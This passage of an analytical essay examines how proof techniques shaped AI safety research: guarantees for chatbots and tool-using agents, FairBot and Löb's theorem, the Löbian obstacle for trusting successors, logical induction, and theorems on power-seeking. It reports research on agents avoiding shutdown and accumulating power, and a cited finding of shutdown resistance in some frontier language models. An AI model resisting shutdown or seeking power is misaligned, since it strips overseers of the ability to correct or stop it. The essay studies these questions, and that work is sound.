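An on-topic answer can still be bad. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a normal answer. The guide model doesn't receive the question, so the system might give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. A weak guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, which matters a great deal in medicine. Emde and colleagues conclude that the method can probably only "shush" a model, not align it.

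They adapted the method from 2023 work by Vyas and colleagues on preventing copyright violations. The technique came first, and the new property has the form that the technique can prove, as we would expect if available proof techniques shape which properties get defined. But deployers also want models to stay on topic to save money and protect their reputations, so for them the property is more than a proxy.

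### Proofs about the network itself

The guarantees described so far concern filters and wrappers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves accuracy bounds for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The transformers it studies are tiny, with one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each token gets. Each model read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. The right answer has an exact mathematical definition, as it does for Turing's factorial, so the paper could aim for something close to functional correctness by proving that accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b.

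There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running a model on all of them is a feasible proof. Ten numbers would give about 10¹⁸ inputs. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, working out the algorithm a trained network has learned. Their models gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied the number that received the most.

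Knowing the structure of the network allowed them to check fewer cases. They showed, for example, that if a model is right on certain simple sequences, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on the sequences that combine them. These are averages over 151 trained models:

| Proof method | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
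| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. As proofs get shorter still, the bound gets worse quickly. The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst about the errors this introduces. As with interval bounds, the worst cases for different parts may be unable to occur together. In one attempt, each approximation error was small, but the proof had to allow for a combined error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

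The property is broad, but proving it required a smaller system. It is also an average, so a bound of 95.31% still allows the model to be wrong on about 787,000 inputs, and an attacker could choose any of them. The method extends in principle to any measure of performance that has a formal specification, but there is no formal specification of "harmful".

The work of Gross and colleagues offers some support for the clarification hypothesis. Among proofs of similar length, those that relied on a more accurate account of the network gave tighter bounds. A proof can therefore test whether someone has understood a network, which is useful even to people who don't need the bound. They admit, though, that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

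### Whether clarity explains the older property

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. For images, they consider the norm ball a necessary but not sufficient test of robustness, and value it because it let researchers compare methods numerically.

This agrees with Goodfellow's explanation that researchers adopted the norm ball because it made scoring easy. Proof techniques may also have influenced the choice, since Rando and colleagues say that explicit limits on the attacker made certified defences possible. The same definition helped with both scoring and proof, so we can't tell from the image research which mattered more.

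When no clear definition was available for language models, most researchers kept the original concern and did without proofs. They could have studied toy versions, such as attacks of a fixed length, and a field that chose only problems suited to its proof techniques would have done so. One opposing view that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has rightly taken on the real problem instead. Researchers who still wanted proofs narrowed the concern until they could prove something about it. Choosing properties because they can be proved therefore seems to describe the people who prove things better than it describes everyone who works on attacks and defences.

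Rando and colleagues are too pessimistic when they see "little hope" of building principled defences. Erase-and-check and domain certification both have exact guarantees, though for narrower properties than the one people care about. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues advise returning to well-defined sub-problems, with the norm ball as the example to follow, because they argue that researchers who can't solve these have little hope with vague ones. Tramèr is one of the four authors, so they knew how far the norm-ball property can depart from human judgement.

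### Guarantees for agents

A forbidden action is easier to define than a harmful text. Rando and colleagues note that if an attacker tries to make an AI agent send an unauthorised email, one can check whether the email was sent. Several papers from 2026 therefore prove properties of the software between a language model and its tools.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, start with a list of yes-or-no facts written by an engineer, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory. For each combination of facts, a filter permits certain actions, always including a halt that hands control to a person. They use logs of past runs to estimate where each action leads, allow for statistical error, and calculate the worst any model could do with the permitted actions. If a permitted action had a 1% chance of causing irreversible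 harm each time it was used, the worst model would keep repeating it. Over 20 steps the probability of harm would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so the filter would have to restrict that action to meet a limit of 5%.

The resulting bound holds with a chosen level of confidence for every model behind the filter, so an operator can replace the model without redoing the calculation. Tests with seven controllers, six of them built on language models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

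The list of facts may omit something that matters for safety. If it has no entry for confidential content, for example, an email that leaks a secret looks the same as any other email. The main theorem also assumes that, given the facts and the chosen action, nothing else in the agent's history affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei prove a weaker bound for cases where this assumption is only roughly true, but a discrepancy of 0.01 can add as much as 0.1 to the probability of harm over 20 steps.

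*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives each action a precondition and a postcondition, as Albarghouthi does for networks. A small program blocks any action that fails the check, but somebody still has to write the conditions. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) goes further and proves that an agent can never reach a state that breaks a fixed set of rules, whatever the language model does. The theorem assumes that the system has faithfully translated people's intentions from ordinary language into formal terms, and the paper calls this translation an active research problem.

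## How self-reference theorems and betting arguments shaped agent foundations

The guarantees for agents described above restrict what a language model can do but don't describe how it reasons. Researchers in agent foundations look for a mathematical account of how agents reason and choose when they are part of the world they act in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such agents with those of traditional theory, which stand outside their environment, can model it in every detail and never have to think about themselves. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world and include the system itself.

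Much of the work on agent foundations comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The concern is that people might build a very capable AI system without understanding why its reasoning works, and so without knowing when it would fail. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein list several problems, including decision theory, uncertainty about mathematical facts, and "Vingean reflection" (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself). These problems have no dataset or agreed test, so researchers had to write the definitions themselves. They relied heavily on two proof techniques: self-reference theorems from mathematical logic and betting arguments from the philosophy of probability.

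### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. These are one player's payoffs in the version used by Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, but each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

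Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they move. In the 1980s, Howard and McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but if someone adds a comment to one of two copies, they both defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to predict the opponent's move. If the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating itself, and neither finishes.

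Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proofs instead of simulations. Their main example is a program called FairBot:

> FairBot cooperates with X if Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since one can encode programs and proofs as numbers, PA can also express statements about programs and about its own proofs. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

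When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both cooperate. This is hard to see because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that neither will find one and both will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and every one of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

### Löb's theorem and the proof of cooperation

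The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem says:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this statement only when it can also prove φ, even though the statement seems harmless for any φ. When φ is 0 = 1, the statement means that PA never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

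To prove Löb's theorem, one uses a standard construction, diagonalization, to write a sentence ψ that refers to itself. In effect, ψ says "if PA proves me, then φ". The proof then runs as follows:

1. PA proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
2. Suppose PA proves ψ. Then PA also proves □ψ → φ, by step 1. It can check its own proof of ψ too, so it proves □ψ. Together these give φ. PA can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
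3. The theorem assumes that PA proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. That is what ψ says, so PA has proved ψ.
5. Since PA has proved ψ, it also proves □ψ. By step 3, it proves φ.

For two FairBots, let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues then argue:

> □B → A and □A → B (from FairBot's definition)
>
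> □(A and B) → (□A and □B) (a proof of both is a proof of each)
>
> □(A and B) → (A and B) (from the two lines above)
>
> A and B (by Löb's theorem)

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

The result depends on how the rule is written. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, by the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates", even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's because it cooperates by default. So Löb's theorem shows that agents which act on a proof of a certain kind will find that proof, not that rational agents cooperate. FairBot's designers chose a kind of proof that leads to cooperation.

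### What the proof technique required

Barasz and colleagues are open about how the proof technique shaped their definitions. They found proofs about programs that call on each other "generally difficult and untidy", so they worked with formulas of arithmetic instead of real programs and allowed proofs of any length. They call this a "bait-and-switch" and justify it by noting that logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

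They also defined a class of "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards them and towards simpler agents. A computer can work out how any two modal agents will treat each other. Howard and McAfee's program is not in the class, because it responds to the exact code of its opponent instead of the opponent's behaviour.

A property can hold among modal agents and fail outside that class. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot by defecting while JustBot cooperates. No modal agent can do this, because every modal agent acts the same way toward JustBot as toward FairBot. JustBot is therefore safe against every opponent the theory covers, much as a certified classifier is safe against every change inside the norm ball.

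Another definition, that of PrudentBot, contains a condition that comes purely from the proof. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would raise its payoff by 1. PrudentBot fixes this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It has to look for this second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because PA has no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could no longer cooperate with itself. Nothing in the everyday idea of prudence corresponds to the extra axiom, which makes PrudentBot what Lakatos called a proof-generated concept.

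The theory also produced a negative result that does not depend on the details of PA. No agent is best in the sense of doing at least as well as any other against every opponent, because for any agent X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. The same difficulty arises among modal agents, because whenever two of them behave differently, some third modal agent rewards one and punishes the other. Barasz and colleagues could not find a satisfactory definition of the best agent and left it as an open problem.

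They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent agents would cooperate in practice, because real agents do not reliably exchange source code and the computations might be impossibly long.

### Limiting the length of proofs

Critch removed one of these idealisations. His FairBot searches only for proofs of up to k characters, plus an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code, so it always stops. The difficulty is that Löb's argument uses proofs about proofs, which are longer than the originals, so the argument might exceed the limit. Write □ₙ for "provable in at most n characters". Critch proved that if PA, or a similar system, proves

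> □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k

then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided that the limit f(k) grows fast enough. In a proof system designed for efficient checking, it has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. FairBot's limit is at least k, which is far more than enough, so two copies with a large enough k cooperate. The result extends to different programs with different limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

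Critch's FairBot could run on a real computer in principle, but it would be extremely slow. If it tried every string of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 50 symbols, it would have about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings to try. A cleverer search would help, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

Programs can achieve the same cooperation without searching for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. Because each level of simulation has this chance of stopping, the simulation eventually ends. With ε = 0.05, two copies stop after 20 levels on average and both cooperate, but the program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects. The paper shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. The definition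 of robust cooperation between programs therefore doesn't need to mention Löb's theorem, which is one way to achieve it.

Researchers still use the proof-based version. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem in an appendix. But the theory is hardest to apply to the AI that people now build. Against a large neural network, FairBot would have to prove what the network will do, and the verification tools described earlier work poorly on transformers of 70,000 parameters. FairBot would probably find no proof and defect, even if the network was going to cooperate.

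### How the same theorem blocked trust in a successor

An AI system might rewrite its own code or build a better replacement, and its safeguards might not survive the change. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that would approve building agents much like themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in some formal system T that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent knows that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b really is safe, it needs to prove

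> □(b is safe) → (b is safe)

for every action the successor might take. But by Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only for actions that it can already prove safe. The agent would have to check the successor's actions one by one in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work out things the agent can't.

FairBot benefits from the same theorem because its code guarantees a statement of this form for one particular φ, and φ then follows. To trust its successor, an agent needs such statements for a whole range of φ it hasn't examined, but the theorem rules this out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. One workaround is to give the successor a weaker proof system that T can prove sound. But the successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

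Relaxing the rule can cause a different failure. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes the "procrastination paradox", in which an agent must ensure that a button gets pressed someday, but may wait if it can prove that its successor will ensure this. The successor follows the same rule. If each agent trusts the next one's reasoning, each can justify waiting, and no agent ever presses the button.

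The original concern did not involve formal proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. At least part of the problem therefore came from choosing to model agents as theorem provers, as the selection hypothesis would suggest.

Changing the model removed the obstacle but did not solve the original problem. Demski and colleagues consider agents that choose the option with the highest expected utility. Their first result concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance, covering everything it might observe. If only outward behaviour affects how well a plan turns out, then any plan that involves rewriting the agent's code has an equally good alternative that behaves the same way without the rewriting. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to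 modify itself. Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines all the agent's actions, so there is no later self for it to trust.

In their second result, the agent decides one step at a time, which is closer to the original question. But the proof assumes that the agent never faces a problem coordinating each decision with its others. They say the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. They then look for weaker assumptions, and concede that such theorems are far from giving practical advice.

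The newer work does describe the concern more clearly. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would prefer not to modify the other when given the chance. This definition doesn't mention proofs, and it applies to people as well as machines. It covers whether people can justifiably trust an AI system, and whether the system would be content to let people correct it or switch it off. The clarification hypothesis predicts this kind of change in how a concern is described in plain language, though here the change took twelve years and a different technique.

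### A market in mathematical claims

Betting arguments offered a way to reason about mathematics without waiting for proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with two kinds of uncertainty. A person might not know what a computer will print because its input depends on a coin toss they haven't seen, or because they know the input and the program but haven't worked out the answer. Thinking harder helps only in the second case, for example if the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

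Standard probability theory handles only the first kind. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, in the logician's sense that it can't be false when 1 + 1 = 2 is true. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of every digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Logicians and philosophers had known about this problem since at least 1950.

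A traditional defence of probability theory says that a person whose beliefs break its rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Avoiding every such loss is too demanding for a reasoner with limited time, because anybody who knows one more mathematical fact can win money from the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the requirement. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Prices change daily while a slow theorem prover outputs more proofs. A trader follows a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, a common definition of efficient computation.

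A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Before the theorem prover announces the proof, the trader has risked 50 cents a day for a finite number of days. Afterwards it makes 50 cents a day for ever. The logical induction criterion is:

> No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

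A trader's holdings on a given day are valued under every assignment of true and false that the announced proofs have not yet ruled out. A trader can therefore profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of φ and ψ is true. A trader who has bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10, even if nobody ever settles which statement is true.

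Self-reference causes trouble here too. One example is the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". It is true if the price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. No price would satisfy traders who switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

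They use this fact to construct a market that meets the criterion. Each day, an algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader with limits on its losses, then sets prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing.

The proofs also influenced these definitions. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose polynomial time because it has mathematical features "that are convenient for our purposes", and that stricter limits would also work. They had less choice about continuity, because they argue that accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs require something like it. Continuity here resembles uniform convergence, a condition that mathematicians found by asking what the proof of Cauchy's theorem needed.

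### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 features that earlier writers had wanted from good reasoning about mathematics. They aimed for only two of these when designing their algorithm.

| Desired feature | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An algorithm can calculate the probabilities; no efficient trader can exploit them | Built in |
| Ten others, including consistent beliefs in the limit, good calibration and trust in one's own future beliefs | Follow from the criterion |
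| Certainty about a general claim after seeing all its instances | Impossible together with other features on the list |
| Efficient enough to use in practice; able to choose what to think about | Not achieved |
| Sensible answers about impossible suppositions; crediting a new theory for explaining old evidence | Unclear |

The proof of each of the ten features describes a trader who would profit if the market lacked that feature. For example, if the price of some statement kept rising and falling forever, a trader could buy low and sell high without limit, so every price must eventually settle. Another trader looks for theorems that are easy to list but hard to prove. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The statement that it does so on input n is easy to write down, but confirming it might take years. If the market kept underpricing such statements, the trader could buy them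 and wait for the theorem prover to confirm them. Their prices must therefore approach $1 long before the prover reaches them.

One of the ten is relevant to the problem of successors. A logical inductor (any reasoner that meets the criterion) learns to trust its own future beliefs. In contrast, Gödel and others had shown that strong forms of self-trust are impossible in a system of formal proofs. This supports the stepping-stone view, since the later definition covers a case where the earlier one failed.

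The guarantees hold only in the long run, however. The market would still satisfy the criterion with any prices at all on the first million days, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. The criterion therefore doesn't ensure that the reasoner's beliefs are sensible on any particular day, including the day it has to make an important decision.

There is no general rule for how long one must wait, either. Suppose a program could name, for any statement, a day by which its price must be close to $1 if the statement is provable. One could then decide whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether the price was still too low after that day. If the statement had no proof, its price would settle below $1, and the check would eventually find it too low. But logicians have proved that no program can decide provability in general.

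Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. They state both limitations plainly and do not present the algorithm as a design for an AI system, but the limitations are serious for a theory meant to help people build reliable agents.

### The dispute over deconfusion

MIRI defended such work as a way to think more clearly. Its director, Nate Soares, called this aim "deconfusion" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* and gave infinity as an example. Excellent mathematicians in 1700 talked nonsense about infinity, and students today can avoid doing so because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. On this view, logical induction can be useful even if no computer ever runs it. Soares presented MIRI's new research as other ways of addressing the same confusions.

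John Wentworth, an independent researcher, gave a more specific argument in a 2022 post, *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation*. He argued that a rough proxy for what we want breaks down once something optimises hard for it, whereas the right formal definition does not. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking a secret by radio, and designs it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the secret. The signal can still leak information. If the secret is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the device broadcasts its square, the correlation is zero, but a broadcast of 0 reveals the secret. If the engineer instead ensures that the signal and the secret have zero mutual information, no analysis of the signal can tell an adversary anything about the secret.

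This gives researchers a reason to reject definitions that are merely easy to prove things about. The norm ball failed in the way Wentworth describes, when researchers looked for images that satisfied the definition and fooled the classifier anyway. But the argument provides no way to recognise the right definition of trust or agency before such a failure. In a review of other people's research plans, Soares credited Wentworth's search for a common format of concepts with trying to attack the actual problem, but doubted it would work.

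Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explained his doubts about MIRI's programme in a 2017 post. He thought this kind of theory was unlikely to apply to the first very capable AI systems, and noted that it had few advocates among AI researchers. He thought training systems to learn reasoning from people was more promising. So far, developers have built the most capable systems by training neural networks rather than deriving them from a theory of ideal reasoning. That counts against using the theory to design AI systems, though it doesn't settle whether the concepts help people think about trained ones.

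In his 2018 post *Realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo questioned a deeper assumption, that rationality can be defined exactly. He compared momentum, which has an exact formula that works for billiard balls and planets alike, with evolutionary fitness, which is a useful idea but has no simple formula. A rabbit's fitness, for example, depends on countless details of the animal and its surroundings. Ngo thought that people who expect to find an ideal decision theory are assuming that rationality is like momentum, and he was sceptical. If it is more like fitness, it may have no exact definition.

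Demski replied in a 2020 review of the post that his view was closer to the comparison with fitness, but that the case for studying rationality did not depend much on the difference. Biologists learn a good deal from the mathematics of fitness. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the difference mattered, because people can't build many layers of reasoning on an imprecise theory. His objection seems strongest where researchers hope to guarantee the behaviour of a real system, since that requires a long chain of reasoning from the theory to the machine. It has less force against the more modest aim of avoiding mistakes.

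Logical induction gives some support both to the view that good reasoning has a compact theory and to the view that it does not. Ten features that philosophers and mathematicians had proposed separately turned out to follow from one criterion, as one would expect if such a theory existed. But the criterion did not provide efficiency or a way to choose what to think about, and any working agent needs both. Those parts of rationality may, like evolutionary fitness, have no compact theory.

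Vanessa Kosoy, who has been a research associate at MIRI, shares the hope for a mathematical theory of intelligence, but her *Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018) uses different tools, drawn from the theories of machine learning and computational complexity. A typical guarantee there limits an agent's regret, which is the reward it could have earned with the best available strategy minus the reward it did earn. If regret after T steps is at most √T, an agent loses at most 100 units over 10,000 steps, or an average of 0.01 per step. Unlike the logical induction criterion, such a bound applies at a particular date.

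This technique also favours certain assumptions. Standard regret bounds assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, because an agent that learns by trial and error can only discover that an action is fatal by taking it. That is a poor assumption for safety research, where irreversible mistakes are the main concern. Kosoy let the agent hand a decision to an advisor, in practice a person, and proved a regret bound for environments where some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that the advisor avoids those mistakes.

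## How the assumption of optimal behaviour shaped definitions of power-seeking, shutdown and reward hacking

Kosoy's regret bounds measure how far an agent falls short of the best available strategy. Other researchers have assumed that the agent already follows the best strategy and asked whether it would gather power, stop people from switching it off, or exploit mistakes in the goal it was given.

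Most of this work uses Markov decision processes, the standard model for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Each process has a set of states, such as the possible screens of a video game, and a set of actions. The current state and the chosen action determine how likely each next state is. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

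Predicting what a trained network will do would require knowing its design, its training data and much else about how it learned. An optimal policy depends only on the environment, the rewards and the discount factor γ. It also never takes an action when another would earn more reward, a condition that is easy to use in a proof. But no real system behaves optimally in a complex environment.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

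In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that very capable AI systems would tend to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Sceptics replied that this projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by defining power mathematically.

They start from a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V*(s) for the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect from state s. The definition averages over many possible reward functions R:

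> POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever averages 1/2. The average rises to 2/3 if the agent can settle in the better of two states, and to 3/4 if it can settle in the best of three, so an agent with more options has more POWER.

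The main argument counts reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can go left and die at once to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Take any three different values, say 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to the outcomes in every possible order:

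| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is best in four of the six cases. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's turns every case where death is best into one where survival is best, and no two cases turn into the same one. Survival is therefore best in at least as many cases as death, whatever the three values are.

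Turner and colleagues prove this for much larger environments. Suppose one action opens up a set of possible futures containing a copy of everything that another action makes possible, and the agent can reach these futures only through the two actions. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. A related theorem covers agents that maximise only long-run average reward. Researchers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. For most rearrangements, some other final state is better, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

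The proof does answer the sceptics' point about instincts, since it doesn't rely on anything like a fear of death. The mathematics also corrected the informal argument by showing that keeping options open is not always the best strategy for most goals. Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes an environment in which, for one distribution of rewards, a path that leaves no further choices has about a 91% chance of being optimal. The theorems therefore need conditions that rule out such cases, much as Seidel responded to the counterexample to Cauchy's theorem.

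The original concern was about power over people, but the definition of POWER doesn't include other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but say they do not yet formally understand when this happens.

### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument doesn't need optimal behaviour. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and selects an outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving. In the simplest version of their definition, the procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement of the parameter reverses every preference for A:

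> If the procedure favours A given θ, it favours B given the rearranged θ.

So at least as many versions of any parameter lead to B as lead to A. If n different rearrangements work and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many versions lead to B as lead to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because one can swap the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's.

The theorem covers perfect maximisers and also a simple program that learns by trial and error. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to reinforcement learning using the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards could make it seek out the others. Changing the rewards probably could redirect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better. They speculate that better training methods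 will generally be more retargetable, and that present systems have seemed safe partly because they were not capable enough to seek power.

The theorem also covers a program that ignores its utility function and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random. It survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve surviving, but nobody would say that it seeks power. By dropping optimality, Turner and Tadepalli made the theorem apply to more systems, but also made it clearer that the result depends on how many outcomes lie on each side.

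### What the count says about trained systems

In May 2023 Turner added a note to his post, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main objection was that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust a network's weights, and the trained network need not be trying to obtain it. A critic had told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, and he later wrote that he had been very wrong to disagree.

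Turner (2024) also disputes the step from "most possible systems do this" to "training will probably produce a system that does this" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. His example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so a counting argument implies that the network will fail on new problems. It didn't, because training is much more likely to produce some functions than others. Turner thinks the 2022 paper has a better chance of applying to real systems than the original. He still worries about people deliberately building AI agents for large projects, but doesn't think counting arguments show that language models will become dangerous without this.

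The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, if a Pac-Man player could choose among five colours for the "game over" screen, and each colour counted as a separate outcome, death would be best in five-sevenths of the rearrangements.

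Accepting the result for Dreamland would imply that there is an easy way to make agents harmless. It is more sensible to reply that an intelligent agent would see little difference between one dream and another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranged goals reveal much about the goals a system is likely to have. If a man would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, that isn't luck, even though swapping the values he places on the two acts would reverse his preference. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad expects that sufficiently intelligent systems would learn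 that disempowering humanity is wrong, but the theorem can't support or refute this because it is a claim about training.

Researchers can instead test for shutdown resistance directly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for turning records of an agent's behaviour into shutdown tests. It cites *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). The finding in that title fits Omohundro's informal argument, since a system can't finish a task once it is switched off, and is much better evidence about trained systems than a count of reward functions.

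The definition of POWER therefore clarified one part of the concern by showing that a motive to survive can arise from ordinary goals. It also replaced the question of whether AI systems would take power from people with the theorem's question of how many goals favour keeping options open. The selection hypothesis explains this replacement well, though it doesn't predict that the main author would disown the interpretation.

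### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

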